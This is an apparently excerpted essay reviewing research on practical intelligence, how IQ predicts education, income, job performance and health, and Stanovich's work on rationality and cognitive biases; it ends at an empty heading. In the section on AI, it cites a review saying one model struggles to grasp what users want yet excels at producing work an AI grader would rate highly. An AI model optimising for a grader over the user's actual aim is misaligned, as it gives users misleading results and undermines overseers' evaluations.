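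Practice can't make every problem well defined. A mechanic repairs hundreds of cars and soon finds out whether each repair worked, but most people choose a career only a few times, wait years to see the result and never find out how the alternative would have turned out.

### Sternberg's practical intelligence

Psychologists were looking for a second ability long before Mastroianni. Hedlund and colleagues trace the idea to a distinction between academic and practical problems that Ulric Neisser drew in 1976 and Robert Sternberg later developed. Academic problems come from someone else, include all the necessary information, and have one correct answer and one way to reach it. With practical problems, people often have to work out what the problem is and find the missing information, and there may be several acceptable solutions, each with drawbacks. This distinction is close to Mastroianni's,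 but it adds that somebody has to notice the problem and put it into words, which the examiner has already done on a test.

In *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984), Sternberg defined intelligent behaviour partly as adapting to, shaping and selecting the real-world environments that matter to one's life. The later version of the theory distinguishes analytical, creative and practical abilities, and conventional tests mainly measure the analytical one. In *The Theory of Successful Intelligence as a Basis for Gifted Education* (2002), Sternberg and Grigorenko treat success as something people define for themselves. Practical intelligence is therefore close to the ability to achieve one's goals, and it includes knowing when to leave a bad situation for a better one.

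Sternberg uses the term "tacit knowledge" for practical know-how that people pick up from experience, use in pursuing their goals and often can't easily put into words. An army company commander gave researchers an example from serving under a battalion commander who micromanaged. He handled whatever he could himself and took only two problems to his superior, one about a lieutenant's marriage and one about a gang among the soldiers. Another company commander, who constantly took routine matters to the same superior, lost his command after 12 months.

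Hedlund and colleagues cite studies of people who had this kind of know-how but did not do especially well on academic tests. Grocery shoppers who could work out which items were the best value did less well on a written maths test. Among racetrack handicappers, who predict the odds on horses, the ability to use complex calculations was unrelated to IQ. These studies show that a person can become very good at a demanding task without a high IQ, but not that the same person would be good at other practical tasks.

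To test tacit knowledge, researchers collect real incidents from which people learned something on the job that nobody had taught them. One question might describe a manager whose two subordinates are arguing. The test-taker rates several responses, such as meeting each subordinate separately or bringing them together to air their grievances. The score usually depends on how closely the ratings match those of experts. A test can therefore include problems without an indisputable answer, contrary to the first step of Mastroianni's argument. However, someone with a better idea than the experts would lose marks.

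Hedlund and colleagues summarise about 15 years of results on tacit knowledge. Scores had almost no correlation with verbal reasoning among students, business managers and salespeople. Among military leaders, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.25. In one Kenyan study it was negative, perhaps because the community valued practical skills more than academic ones. Among civilian managers and military leaders, people at higher levels had higher tacit knowledge scores, but those who had served longer in a job or organisation had lower ones. The researchers suggest that people who learn from experience may change positions more often.

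Tacit knowledge scores also correlated with salaries, sales, and how often other researchers cited an academic psychologist's work. In one study of business executives, tacit knowledge explained 32% of the variance in performance on a management simulation, beyond what an IQ test explained. A correlation of about 0.57 would explain that much by itself. The figure for the leadership of military officers was much lower, at 4 to 6%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24.

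### The dispute over the evidence

Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, attacked the claim that there is a general factor of practical intelligence that is distinct from *g* and predicts success at least as well. She wrote that the evidence "collapses" on close examination, and argued that Sternberg and his co-authors ignored contrary findings and reported their own results selectively. She added that, whatever their results, a small set of mostly poorly documented studies in five occupations could not overturn the view that *g* is the only highly general mental ability.

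Her point about the five occupations especially weakens the case for a second general ability. Each test covers lessons from one occupation, such as selling or being an army officer. If each test predicts success in its own field, that may show only that knowing a job helps people do it. To show a general ability, researchers would need to find that people who quickly pick up the unwritten rules of one field also do so in others.

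Riot IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, repeats another of Gottfredson's objections, that practical intelligence would have to be both specific to a context and general across contexts. The company has a commercial interest in this debate, and the two requirements don't really contradict each other. A talent for learning languages could help someone anywhere, even though the French vocabulary they learn with it is useful only with French speakers.

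Who is studied also affects the results. Gottfredson and the other signers had pointed out that when a group has been selected for high intelligence, its members differ less in IQ and other influences count for more. Suppose scores on two tests correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a firm selects its managers so strictly on one test that their scores on it vary only half as much as the population's. Among those managers, the correlation falls to about 0.28. Such selection would make tacit knowledge look more independent of *g* than it is, but it would not by itself reduce a correlation of 0.5 to nearly zero.

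Brody (2003) examined a different set of tests, which Sternberg had designed to measure the three abilities separately. After corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of ability among the people tested, scores on the Cattell test, a conventional intelligence test, correlated at 0.69 with the analytical scores, 0.73 with the creative scores and 0.44 with the practical scores. Brody warns that such corrections rest on assumptions that may be wrong. If the figures are roughly right, the creative test measured much the same thing as the conventional one, while the practical test overlapped with it less.

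Sternberg replied to Gottfredson in the same issue of the journal *Intelligence*, and Gottfredson answered the reply. Neither side gave way on the main point, and Sternberg still called the theory "rigorously validated" in a later article. But the two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko et al., including Sternberg, accept solid evidence that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in many situations. They want to test practical intelligence as well as academic intelligence.

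Sternberg's research gives better support than Mastroianni's for the view that IQ tests leave out something useful for practical problems. This may be know-how that people build up separately in each field. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that the tests also miss much of what makes thinking rational. So the premise that measured intelligence is a capacity to solve any kind of problem is too strong, and so is Mastroianni's claim that poorly defined problems need completely different skills.

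### Mastroianni's prediction about AI

Mastroianni also applied the distinction to machines. He predicted that AI would eventually outperform people at every well-defined problem, but called it "hopeless" at poorly defined ones. By late 2026 that was clearly too pessimistic. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, a model made by Anthropic, to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The task had no single right answer and very few limits, although producing a plan and the first issues is easier than earning the money.

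In One Useful Thing, Mollick calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. When Mollick asked only for something impressive to share with readers, it made a video that Mollick thought was at the level of a human expert working only with code. But it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and Mollick finds its failures harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how fast its abilities improve. If they are right, AI could become good at poorly defined problems well before it changes much about how people live and work.

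Mastroianni defended the prediction in advance by arguing that GPT-3, an early language model, didn't really write film scripts because it was only predicting the next word, which is a well-defined problem. But one could say the same of almost any trained system, however well it handled a vague request, so this defence would make the prediction almost impossible to refute. It also works against his larger claim, because if a system can learn to plan a business largely by predicting words, then skill at a well-defined problem can carry over to a poorly defined one, at least in machines.

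One of his readers worried that an AI given a poorly defined problem would find and solve a well-defined one that nobody wanted solved. In a similar complaint, a review in the newsletter thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often has trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly.

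## Success in education, work, money and health

IQ tests may not capture all of intelligence, but they predict several things that most people want, such as more schooling, a better job and a longer life. The links vary a lot in strength, and researchers still disagree about how much they are due to intelligence itself.

### Education, occupation and income

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) brings together decades of research on careers, including a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) first published in 2007. The meta-analysis used only longitudinal studies, which test people's intelligence first and record their success later. In the best studies, people took the test before age 19, too early for their careers to have affected their scores, and researchers measured their success after age 29. The table gives the results, corrected for measurement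 error. The fourth column uses Dunlap's formula to convert each correlation with intelligence into the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher intelligence score also does better on the outcome.

| Outcome | People in the best studies | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the higher scorer is ahead | Correlation with parents' status | Correlation with school performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
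| Education | 26,504 | 0.56 | 69% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Occupation | 43,304 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Income | 29,152 | 0.23 | 57% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Intelligence predicts education and occupation fairly well, but income only weakly. It is not a much better predictor of any of the three than family background. But income is hard to predict from anything. Of the 17 correlations with income that Strenze lists, the highest is only 0.29, for level of education, and the correlation for conscientiousness is 0.07.

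Surveys of young adults can hide the link between intelligence and income. In Strenze's analysis, the correlation was 0.01 for income at ages 20 to 24 and 0.31 for income at 35 to 39. Stewart-Williams reports a similar rise with age in *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, and suggests that many able people in their early twenties are still studying or trying out jobs. The link also persists into middle age. In *Childhood Cognitive Ability Predicts Adult Financial Well-Being*, intelligence at age ten correlated at 0.24 with monthly income 43 years later.

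Most of this evidence is American, and the link may differ elsewhere. Strenze uses a 2012 survey of adults' skills to compare 22 countries, though the survey tested numeracy, not IQ. Numeracy made the most difference to pay in the United States and some of the least in Norway and Sweden.

Strenze also collects meta-analyses of other kinds of success. Intelligence correlates at 0.28 with promotions and at −0.12 with traffic accidents. It correlates at 0.33 with how productive a leader's group is, but at 0.17 with how highly group members rate the leader. The correlation with success in negotiation is 0.07, although that figure comes from only 862 people.

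The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's theory might explain this unevenness. He proposes that general intelligence evolved to deal with new problems, while older brain mechanisms handle ancient ones such as finding food and cooperating. If so, intelligence should help most at school and in modern jobs. The theory fits the figures for education and negotiation, but it doesn't explain why intelligence is so weakly related to road accidents, since driving is as new as mass schooling.

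### The dispute over job performance

For decades, personnel psychologists put the correlation between mental ability and job performance at about 0.51. The raw correlation was about 0.28, which they raised with statistical corrections.

One correction deals with unreliable ratings. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which weakens any correlation with their ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, one divides 0.28 by √0.6 and gets 0.36. The other correction deals with range restriction: hiring by test score narrows the spread of employees' scores, which weakens the correlation. If the applicants' scores are *k* times as spread out as the employees', the corrected correlation is

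*kr* / √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1))

With *r* = 0.36 and *k* = 1.5, this gives 0.50, close to the traditional figure.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had applied the range correction too widely. The correction suits studies of applicants who take a test and, if hired, are rated later. But many studies test current employees, whom the firm mostly hired on other grounds, so their scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. Earlier meta-analysts had used the first kind of study to estimate how much hiring narrows the range of scores, then applied that estimate to both kinds. Without that step, the estimated validity falls to about 0.31, and the chance that the higher scorer of two people is also the better worker falls from 67% to 60%.

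*Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the psychology society SIOP, reports that structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor. Studies from this century find an even lower correlation between mental ability and job performance, about 0.22 after correction.

Ones and Viswesvaran dispute the revision in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They defend range corrections for studies of existing staff and deny that the true figure is much lower. Existing staff could well be a narrow group, because people choose jobs that suit them and those who struggle tend to leave. Other critics object that the new estimate does not account for job complexity. The test seller RIOT IQ's *Exploring the Link Between IQ and Success* (2026) quotes figures as high as 0.68 for the most complex jobs, but these also depend heavily on corrections.

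The right correction depends partly on the question. An employer wants to know how well a test distinguishes between applicants who would do the job well and those who wouldn't. Someone asking whether intelligence helps people do a job should also count those who never applied because they couldn't have qualified. Almost nobody with an IQ of 75 works as an actuary, so no study of actuaries can show how badly people with that IQ would do. Even a correct figure for applicants may therefore understate how much intelligence matters to the work.

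### Wealth and financial trouble

A 2007 study by the economist Jay Zagorsky, cited by RIOT IQ, linked higher IQ to higher income but not clearly to greater wealth, after adjusting for other differences between people. Among about 7,400 people in a long-running survey of American baby boomers, each extra IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year. Financial distress, such as missed bills, maxed-out credit cards and bankruptcy, did not fall steadily as IQ rose, and at some points higher scorers were more likely to have these problems.

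Higher scorers had more wealth before Zagorsky controlled for other factors. Those factors included schooling and type of work, which are two of the main ways intelligence could make someone richer, so controlling for them removes their contribution. The study suggests that intelligence adds little to wealth beyond these routes, so clever people may be no better at saving or avoiding debt than others with similar education and jobs.

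Swedish evidence suggests otherwise. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, matched military test scores to tax records for the whole population. Ability predicted income from capital almost three times as well as it predicted earnings from work, and the difference remained substantial after they controlled for education, occupation, savings and inheritance. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because this one measured capital income rather than wealth, and in Sweden rather than the United States. But together they leave it unclear how much intelligence helps people manage money.

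### Health and length of life

Higher scorers also live longer. Across 16 long-term studies covering about 1.1 million people, each additional 15 IQ points in childhood or early adulthood was associated with a 24% lower risk of death during follow-ups of 17 to 69 years. If this relationship holds across the whole range of scores, a 30-point advantage would be associated with about a 42% lower risk, since 0.76 × 0.76 is about 0.58.

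Childhood background explains almost none of this link. Education and adult status explain more of it, and controlling for education cut the association by about half. Intelligence may help people get qualifications, which may in turn lead to safer work, better housing and more knowledge about health. Alternatively, a healthy body early in life may both raise test scores and delay death, in which case intelligence would be partly a sign of good health and not a cause of it.

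Illness that ends a career follows a similar pattern. *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age* followed nearly all the Swedish men who were eligible for conscription in 1969–70. Across the whole range of ability, men with lower scores were more likely to go on a disability pension between about 40 and 59. Adjusting for childhood background, personality, health habits, early diagnoses, education and status in middle age reduced the link by 58%.

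### The top of the range

One study seems to support the suspicion that intelligence stops helping above a certain level. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

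Brown, Wai and Chabris seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good* (2021). In four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, they found no point at which more ability stopped helping or began to do harm. Most of the links between ability and education, work, health and social life were either steady trends or close to zero. A straight line explained from 0.2% to about 26% of the variation, depending on the outcome, and allowing the line to bend explained only another 0.1% on average.

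If IQ follows the normal distribution, only about 65 people in a sample of that size would score above 145, too few to settle what happens at the extremes. That requires a sample chosen for extreme ability. In the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth identified 13-year-olds in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,650 of them about four decades later. By then, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. These rates are far higher than in the general population, though about nine in ten of the group held none of these posts.

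Even within the top 1%, the top quarter went on to do better than the bottom quarter on measures such as doctorates, patents and tenure at leading universities. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) describes a rarer group of 259 children, with IQs of about 160 or more. Of these, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents by age 40.

Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. Brown and colleagues started from people's ability and asked how they fared. Keuschnigg and colleagues started from people's pay and asked how able they were. An invented example shows how the answers can diverge. Take 1,000 men of high ability and 9,000 of ordinary ability:

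| | Ordinary pay | Good pay | Top pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability (1,000 men) | 580 | 400 | 20 |
| Ordinary ability (9,000 men) | 8,010 | 900 | 90 |
| Share of each pay group with high ability | 7% | 31% | 18% |

An able man is four times as likely as an ordinary one to get good pay (40% against 10%), but only twice as likely to get top pay (2% against 1%). Although ability helps at every level, the top earners are less able on average than the men just below them, because reaching the top depends more on luck and ordinary men far outnumber able ones.

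Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Denrell and Liu in which this happens step by step. Each agent has a fixed level of skill and goes through a series of trials. Each success makes the next one more likely, so early luck grows into a large advantage. This helps moderately skilled agents much more than the most skilled, who would have succeeded anyway. As a result, the biggest winners are mostly moderately skilled agents with a lucky start. Keuschnigg and colleagues expected a similar process in careers, along with help from well-placed families.

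The Swedish plateau may not exist elsewhere. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö used data on more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024). In both countries, ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners, and the top 1% scored one standard deviation above men with middling pay. In the Finnish data, reported in an earlier draft, Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test percentile of about 60, compared with about 68 at the 90th and 80 in the top 1%. Even so, one in four men near the bottom of the pay scale scored at least as well as the typical man at the 80th percentile of earnings.

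Terviö calls the difference between Finland and Sweden a mystery. One possible explanation is that some of Sweden's ablest high earners take their income as capital gains or dividends, which wage figures miss. The strong link that Bastani and colleagues found between ability and capital income fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Another possible explanation is that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the army's test.

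Top pay can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that wages in Swedish finance surged even though the talent of its workers did not improve. So high pay is weak evidence that a particular person is brilliant. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the Swedish study covered only men and only cognitive skills, and it can't show that a very able person would do as well with less ability.

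### Separating causes from companions

Strenze describes three explanations for the link between IQ and career success. Intelligence may help people solve the problems that come up in study and work. Growing up in an advantaged home may raise both test scores and career prospects. Or schools and employers may select people by their test scores, so that a high score helps whether or not the ability it measures is useful.

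Family background can explain only part of the correlation between IQ and success. If background were the only thing linking the two, their correlation would equal the product of their correlations with background, by the same rule that Spearman used for the general factor. Assuming that IQ correlates with parents' status at 0.4, and using the figures for parents' status in the first table, background alone would produce a correlation of 0.22 between IQ and education, 0.15 with occupation and 0.07 with income. The actual correlations are 0.56, 0.45 and 0.23. In studies that adjust for parents' education, occupation and income, intelligence still predicts success, and in most of them background does too.

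Indexes of parents' status miss much of what goes on in a home, such as how much parents read to their children. Comparing siblings accounts for more of these differences between homes. If the higher-scoring of two sisters usually earns more, the reason can't be their parents' income, neighbourhood or taste in books, which the sisters shared. *More than general intelligence* cites three sibling studies that suggest intelligence has a causal effect on social and economic status.

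Comparing siblings still leaves other possible causes, because siblings can differ in health, personality and the genes they inherit, and any of these could affect both test scores and careers. Test error also matters more than it does in comparisons of unrelated people. With a test reliability of 0.83, the figure Strenze uses, error accounts for 17% of the variation in people's scores. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.5, error accounts for about a third of the variation in the differences between their scores. Sibling studies can therefore make the effect of intelligence look smaller than it is.

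Much of the effect of intelligence on earnings seems to come through education. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) followed earnings from age 20 to 65 and found that most of the gain from higher ability at age ten came through schooling. Intelligence also seems to affect pay after people start work. *A dynamic analysis of the effects of intelligence and socioeconomic background* (Ganzach, 2011) found that family background affected starting pay, while intelligence mainly affected how fast pay rose afterwards.

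Some evidence also suggests that tests themselves give high scorers access to jobs and education. One American study found a stronger link between IQ and income in states where employers used tests more. But Strenze compared workers who had taken a test for their job with those who hadn't, and found only a small difference that could be due to chance. University admission tests probably matter more, since they resemble IQ tests and universities use them to choose students. To that extent, a high score helps people reach their goals because institutions reward it, and it would help less in a society that chose students some other way.

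### Whether income and rank measure a person's own goals

In all these studies, researchers chose the goals for the people they followed. Strenze defends this by defining success as achieving what a society generally considers desirable, and says people usually agree widely on what that is. People who don't care about money still live in a society where money matters. That is a good reason to study income, but it doesn't show that people with higher incomes have got what they wanted.

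Intelligence correlates at −0.11 with the number of children a person has, but this doesn't measure whether people had as many children as they wanted. Someone who hoped for five children and had one fell short of their goal, while someone who wanted none and had none achieved theirs. Similarly, an able lawyer who leaves a big firm to teach will lower the correlation between IQ and income while doing what they set out to do.

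Health is a better proxy for how well people achieve their goals than education is. Nearly everyone wants to avoid early death and disabling illness, whatever else they want, but many people value education mainly as a means to something else.

A direct test would ask people to name their goals, record how hard those goals were, and check years later whether they had achieved them. Studies that use standard measures of success do none of this. The link with intelligence could turn out stronger than the usual correlations if able people do better at goals they care about than at goals researchers picked for them, or weaker if they aim higher and so fall short as often as everyone else. Without such tests, the evidence on income and rank can show only that intelligence helps people get things that are widely valued.

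### Groups and nations

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that intelligence benefits groups far more than individuals. If he is right, intelligence does more than help people compete for rank, and a society gains when all its members become more intelligent.

Jones tries to explain why income rises more steeply with IQ between countries than within them. Within a country, one extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% higher pay. Between countries, one extra point of average IQ goes with roughly 6% higher income per person. Over 15 points, that compounds to about 16% within a country and about 140% between countries. Jones attributes the difference to benefits that spread to other people. Higher scorers tend to save more, which gives everyone more capital to work with, and they cooperate more when they deal with the same people repeatedly, which makes government and business more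 trustworthy.

Teamwork can also spread the benefits, so that a worker gains much more from having able colleagues than from being able. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each done by a different worker, one mistake ruins it, and the team shares its earnings equally. If every worker gets their step right 90% of the time, 35% of the products will work. A worker who improves to 95% alone raises everyone's pay, including their own, by less than 6%. If the other nine improve to 95% instead, that worker's pay rises by 63%.

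Evidence from comparisons between countries is much weaker than the reasoning. Much of it relies on national IQ figures compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had no test results for many countries and used figures from neighbouring countries instead. Some of the results they did have came from small or unrepresentative samples. Other psychologists, who chose African samples by stricter rules, found an average for sub-Saharan Africa more than ten points higher. Scores also depend on schooling and familiarity with tests, so they are poor measures of any underlying difference in ability between populations.

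Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether intelligence makes countries richer or wealth raises test scores. Rich countries can pay for good schools, food and medical care, all of which can raise scores. Scores also change within countries, and Terviö notes that Finnish conscripts' results rose gradually from one year's recruits to the next. Prosperity could therefore produce much of the link that Jones attributes to intelligence. Countries also differ in their laws, history and natural resources, and there are too few countries to separate all these influences.

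Some researchers use international school tests instead, which have larger and more carefully chosen samples. Economists have found that the economies of countries with higher scores grow faster. *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity* reports that the link with productivity gets steeper at higher levels of ability. But school tests measure what pupils have learned, so these results may reflect good teaching as much as intelligence. Studies of work teams avoid comparing nations. Strenze cites a meta-analysis in which teams with more intelligent members did better at their tasks, though this doesn't show that intelligence helps a team more than it would help its members working alone.

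## Rational thinking as distinct from intelligence

People with the same IQ still differ widely in how well they do. Keith Stanovich argues that they also differ in how rationally they think, and that IQ tests don't measure this. He prefers to let "intelligence" mean what the tests measure and to treat rationality as separate. Sternberg had instead responded to the limits of IQ tests by proposing further kinds of intelligence. Stanovich rejects that approach in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. He writes that most people associate the word "intelligence" with IQ, so stretching it to cover other good qualities only makes IQ look more important.

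In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) use "rationality" to cover both the instrumental and the epistemic kind. They point out that many definitions of intelligence mention good decision making, although nothing on a standard IQ test resembles a decision. IQ could still predict rationality very well if the two were strongly correlated, so much of the dispute is about how strong the correlation is.

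### Why able people give the wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The algebra needed is easy for a university student, yet the psychologist Shane Frederick found that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got such problems wrong.

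Stanovich's explanation starts from a distinction between two types of thinking, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend. Type 1 thinking is automatic and takes little attention. Type 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, and it relies on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which people accept unless Type 2 thinking intervenes. Stanovich then divides Type 2 thinking into a capacity and a disposition. In the bat-and-ball problem, the steps are:

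1. An automatic answer, 10 cents, comes to mind.
2. The person suspects that it could be wrong and decides to check. Stanovich attributes this to the reflective mind, a person's disposition to stop and think.
3. The person sets 10 cents aside and works out another answer. This takes mental capacity, which Stanovich calls the algorithmic mind.
4. The working-out draws on knowledge, in this case simple algebra.

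IQ tests mainly measure the capacity used in the third step. People who take them know they should try hard, and the questions seldom suggest a tempting wrong answer. People's best performance may be a poor guide to their usual performance. Among supermarket cashiers, for example, top scanning speed correlates very weakly with everyday scanning speed.

Another of Stanovich's examples, from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, more clearly separates having an ability from using it. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

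Most people can work through both cases if someone tells them to, or if "cannot be determined" is not among the options, but the original question doesn't prompt them to do so. According to Scientific American, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak found that people with high IQs were only slightly more likely than others to consider both cases without a prompt.

Second thoughts may matter less than the model implies. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), Thompson and colleagues gave people problems in which logic or statistics pointed to one answer and existing beliefs pointed to another. More able reasoners were better at judging by logic or statistics than by belief, while less able reasoners showed the opposite pattern, regardless of the deadline for answering. For more able people, then, the statistical answer may sometimes come to mind first, so they have nothing to override.

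### Missing knowledge and dysrationalia

Stopping to think doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to do the reasoning a problem requires. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that they have the disease is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, the one with the disease will test positive, but so will about 50 of the 999 healthy people, so only about one positive result in 51 is correct. When people are asked for this probability, the most common answer is 95%. People who give that answer have ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

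Stanovich uses the term "mindware", coined by the psychologist David Perkins, for the rules and strategies that such problems require. Another piece of mindware is knowing to look at a control group. In a trial of a treatment, 200 treated patients improved and 75 did not, while 50 untreated patients improved and 15 did not. The improvement rate was 73% with the treatment and 77% without it, but most people conclude that the treatment works because 200 is a large number.

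Mindware should be somewhat related to IQ, since both partly reflect education. But Stanovich argues that intelligent people can easily finish school without learning to reason about probability or test a hypothesis. Some of what people learn also makes them less rational, and Stanovich and West give astrology as an example.

Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", on the model of dyslexia, for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. When two abilities are imperfectly correlated, some people will be high in one and low in the other, so dysrationalia need not be a disorder, even though the word sounds like a diagnosis. Suppose that rationality and IQ are both normally distributed. If they correlate at 0.3, about 38% of people with an IQ of 115 will be below average in rationality, compared with about 16% if they correlate at 0.7.

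### How much ability helps with each bias

Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on tasks that involve probability or scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. By Dunlap's formula, the more intelligent of two people would do better on such a task 56% to 61% of the time.

The link is stronger for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three questions that includes the bat and ball. Scores on it correlated at 0.44 with the SAT, an American university admission test, and at 0.43 with a short IQ test. In a group of 346 students, more than half got all three questions wrong. The students' performance on a set of classic bias problems and logic puzzles correlated at 0.49 with their reflection scores and at 0.41 with their scores on two IQ subtests. The reflection test explained a further 11% of the variance in that performance after the researchers controlled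 for ability, mental control and self-reported thinking habits. This supports Stanovich's idea of a separate disposition, though the comparison favours the reflection test because its questions are themselves problems with a tempting wrong answer.

Many other well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability in seven studies that Stanovich and West reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). The list, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009), includes base-rate neglect, sunk-cost effects (carrying on because of what one has already spent) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). It also includes framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes, as when meat is described as "75% lean" or "25% fat".

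These results depend on how researchers set up the experiment. If everyone sees both descriptions of the meat, an able person may notice that they are equivalent and give consistent answers. Stanovich and West found that the biases were largely independent of ability when each person saw only one version, which is closer to ordinary life, where a shopper sees one label.

But the one-version design also makes a link with ability harder to detect. Researchers can't calculate a bias score for each person, so they have to check whether the gap between the two versions is smaller among abler people. If they split the sample in half by ability, the difference between the two halves' gaps has twice the margin of error of the overall gap. A study large enough to demonstrate a bias can therefore be too small to show that ability reduces it.

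Later evidence is less favourable to Stanovich and West. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) used the one-version design with 404 adults. More able participants showed less anchoring, less outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and less belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable). Ability made no detectable difference to three other biases. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* cites a study by Toplak and colleagues in which intelligence was the only significant predictor of resistance to framing. Zhu and Feldman tested 860 Americans in a repeat of earlier experiments and confirmed most of the original links between skill with numbers and four effects, including framing.

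### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to gather and judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich and West told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told another group the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and asked whether Germany should ban it. In the first group, 78% favoured a ban on sales, compared with 51% in the second. Some of the gap could reflect a reasonable view that Germans should decide what people drive in Germany. The gap was as large among participants with higher cognitive ability as among the rest.

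Other studies of university students gave similar results. Students produced more arguments for their own side of a controversial question than against it, and the imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability. Smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who drank more were less willing to accept the health risks of alcohol. Stanovich's group examined 15 such beliefs and found that students with higher cognitive ability were no less biased on any of them.

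Intelligence does help when people are warned to ignore what they know about the world, although they rarely get such a warning in everyday life. In one type of test that includes the warning, people have to assume that everything people smoke is good for the health, and that people smoke cigarettes. They then judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is absurd but it does follow, and abler people are better at setting aside what they know. This fits Stanovich's model, because people who have been warned don't need the reflective mind to notice that they should ignore their knowledge, which leaves only the part of the task that depends on capacity.

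### Whether skill with numbers makes people more partisan

Ability could even make myside bias worse, if people use it to defend what they already think. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this against the more hopeful view that people disagree about scientific evidence because they don't understand it well enough. They gave participants a problem like the treatment trial above, in which the largest number points to the wrong conclusion. Some participants read that the figures came from a study of a skin treatment, and others read that they came from a study of a gun-control law.

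More numerate people interpreted the skin treatment figures more accurately. When the same figures were about guns, Kahan and colleagues found that answers became less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. They suggest that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting the obvious reading when it suits their politics and looking harder and finding the mistake when it doesn't.

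Numerate people can be more divided than less numerate people and still be right more often. Suppose that 30% of less numerate people get the answer right whichever side it favours, while 80% of numerate people get it right when it suits them and 50% when it doesn't. In this invented example, the numerate group is more accurate in both cases, but the gap between its two sides is 30 percentage points, compared with none in the less numerate group.

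The finding itself is now in doubt. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) fixed its analysis in advance and had enough participants to detect the effect reliably, but did not reproduce it. The evidence that ability fails to reduce myside bias comes from many kinds of experiment, so it is considerably stronger than the evidence that ability increases the bias.

### The bias blind spot

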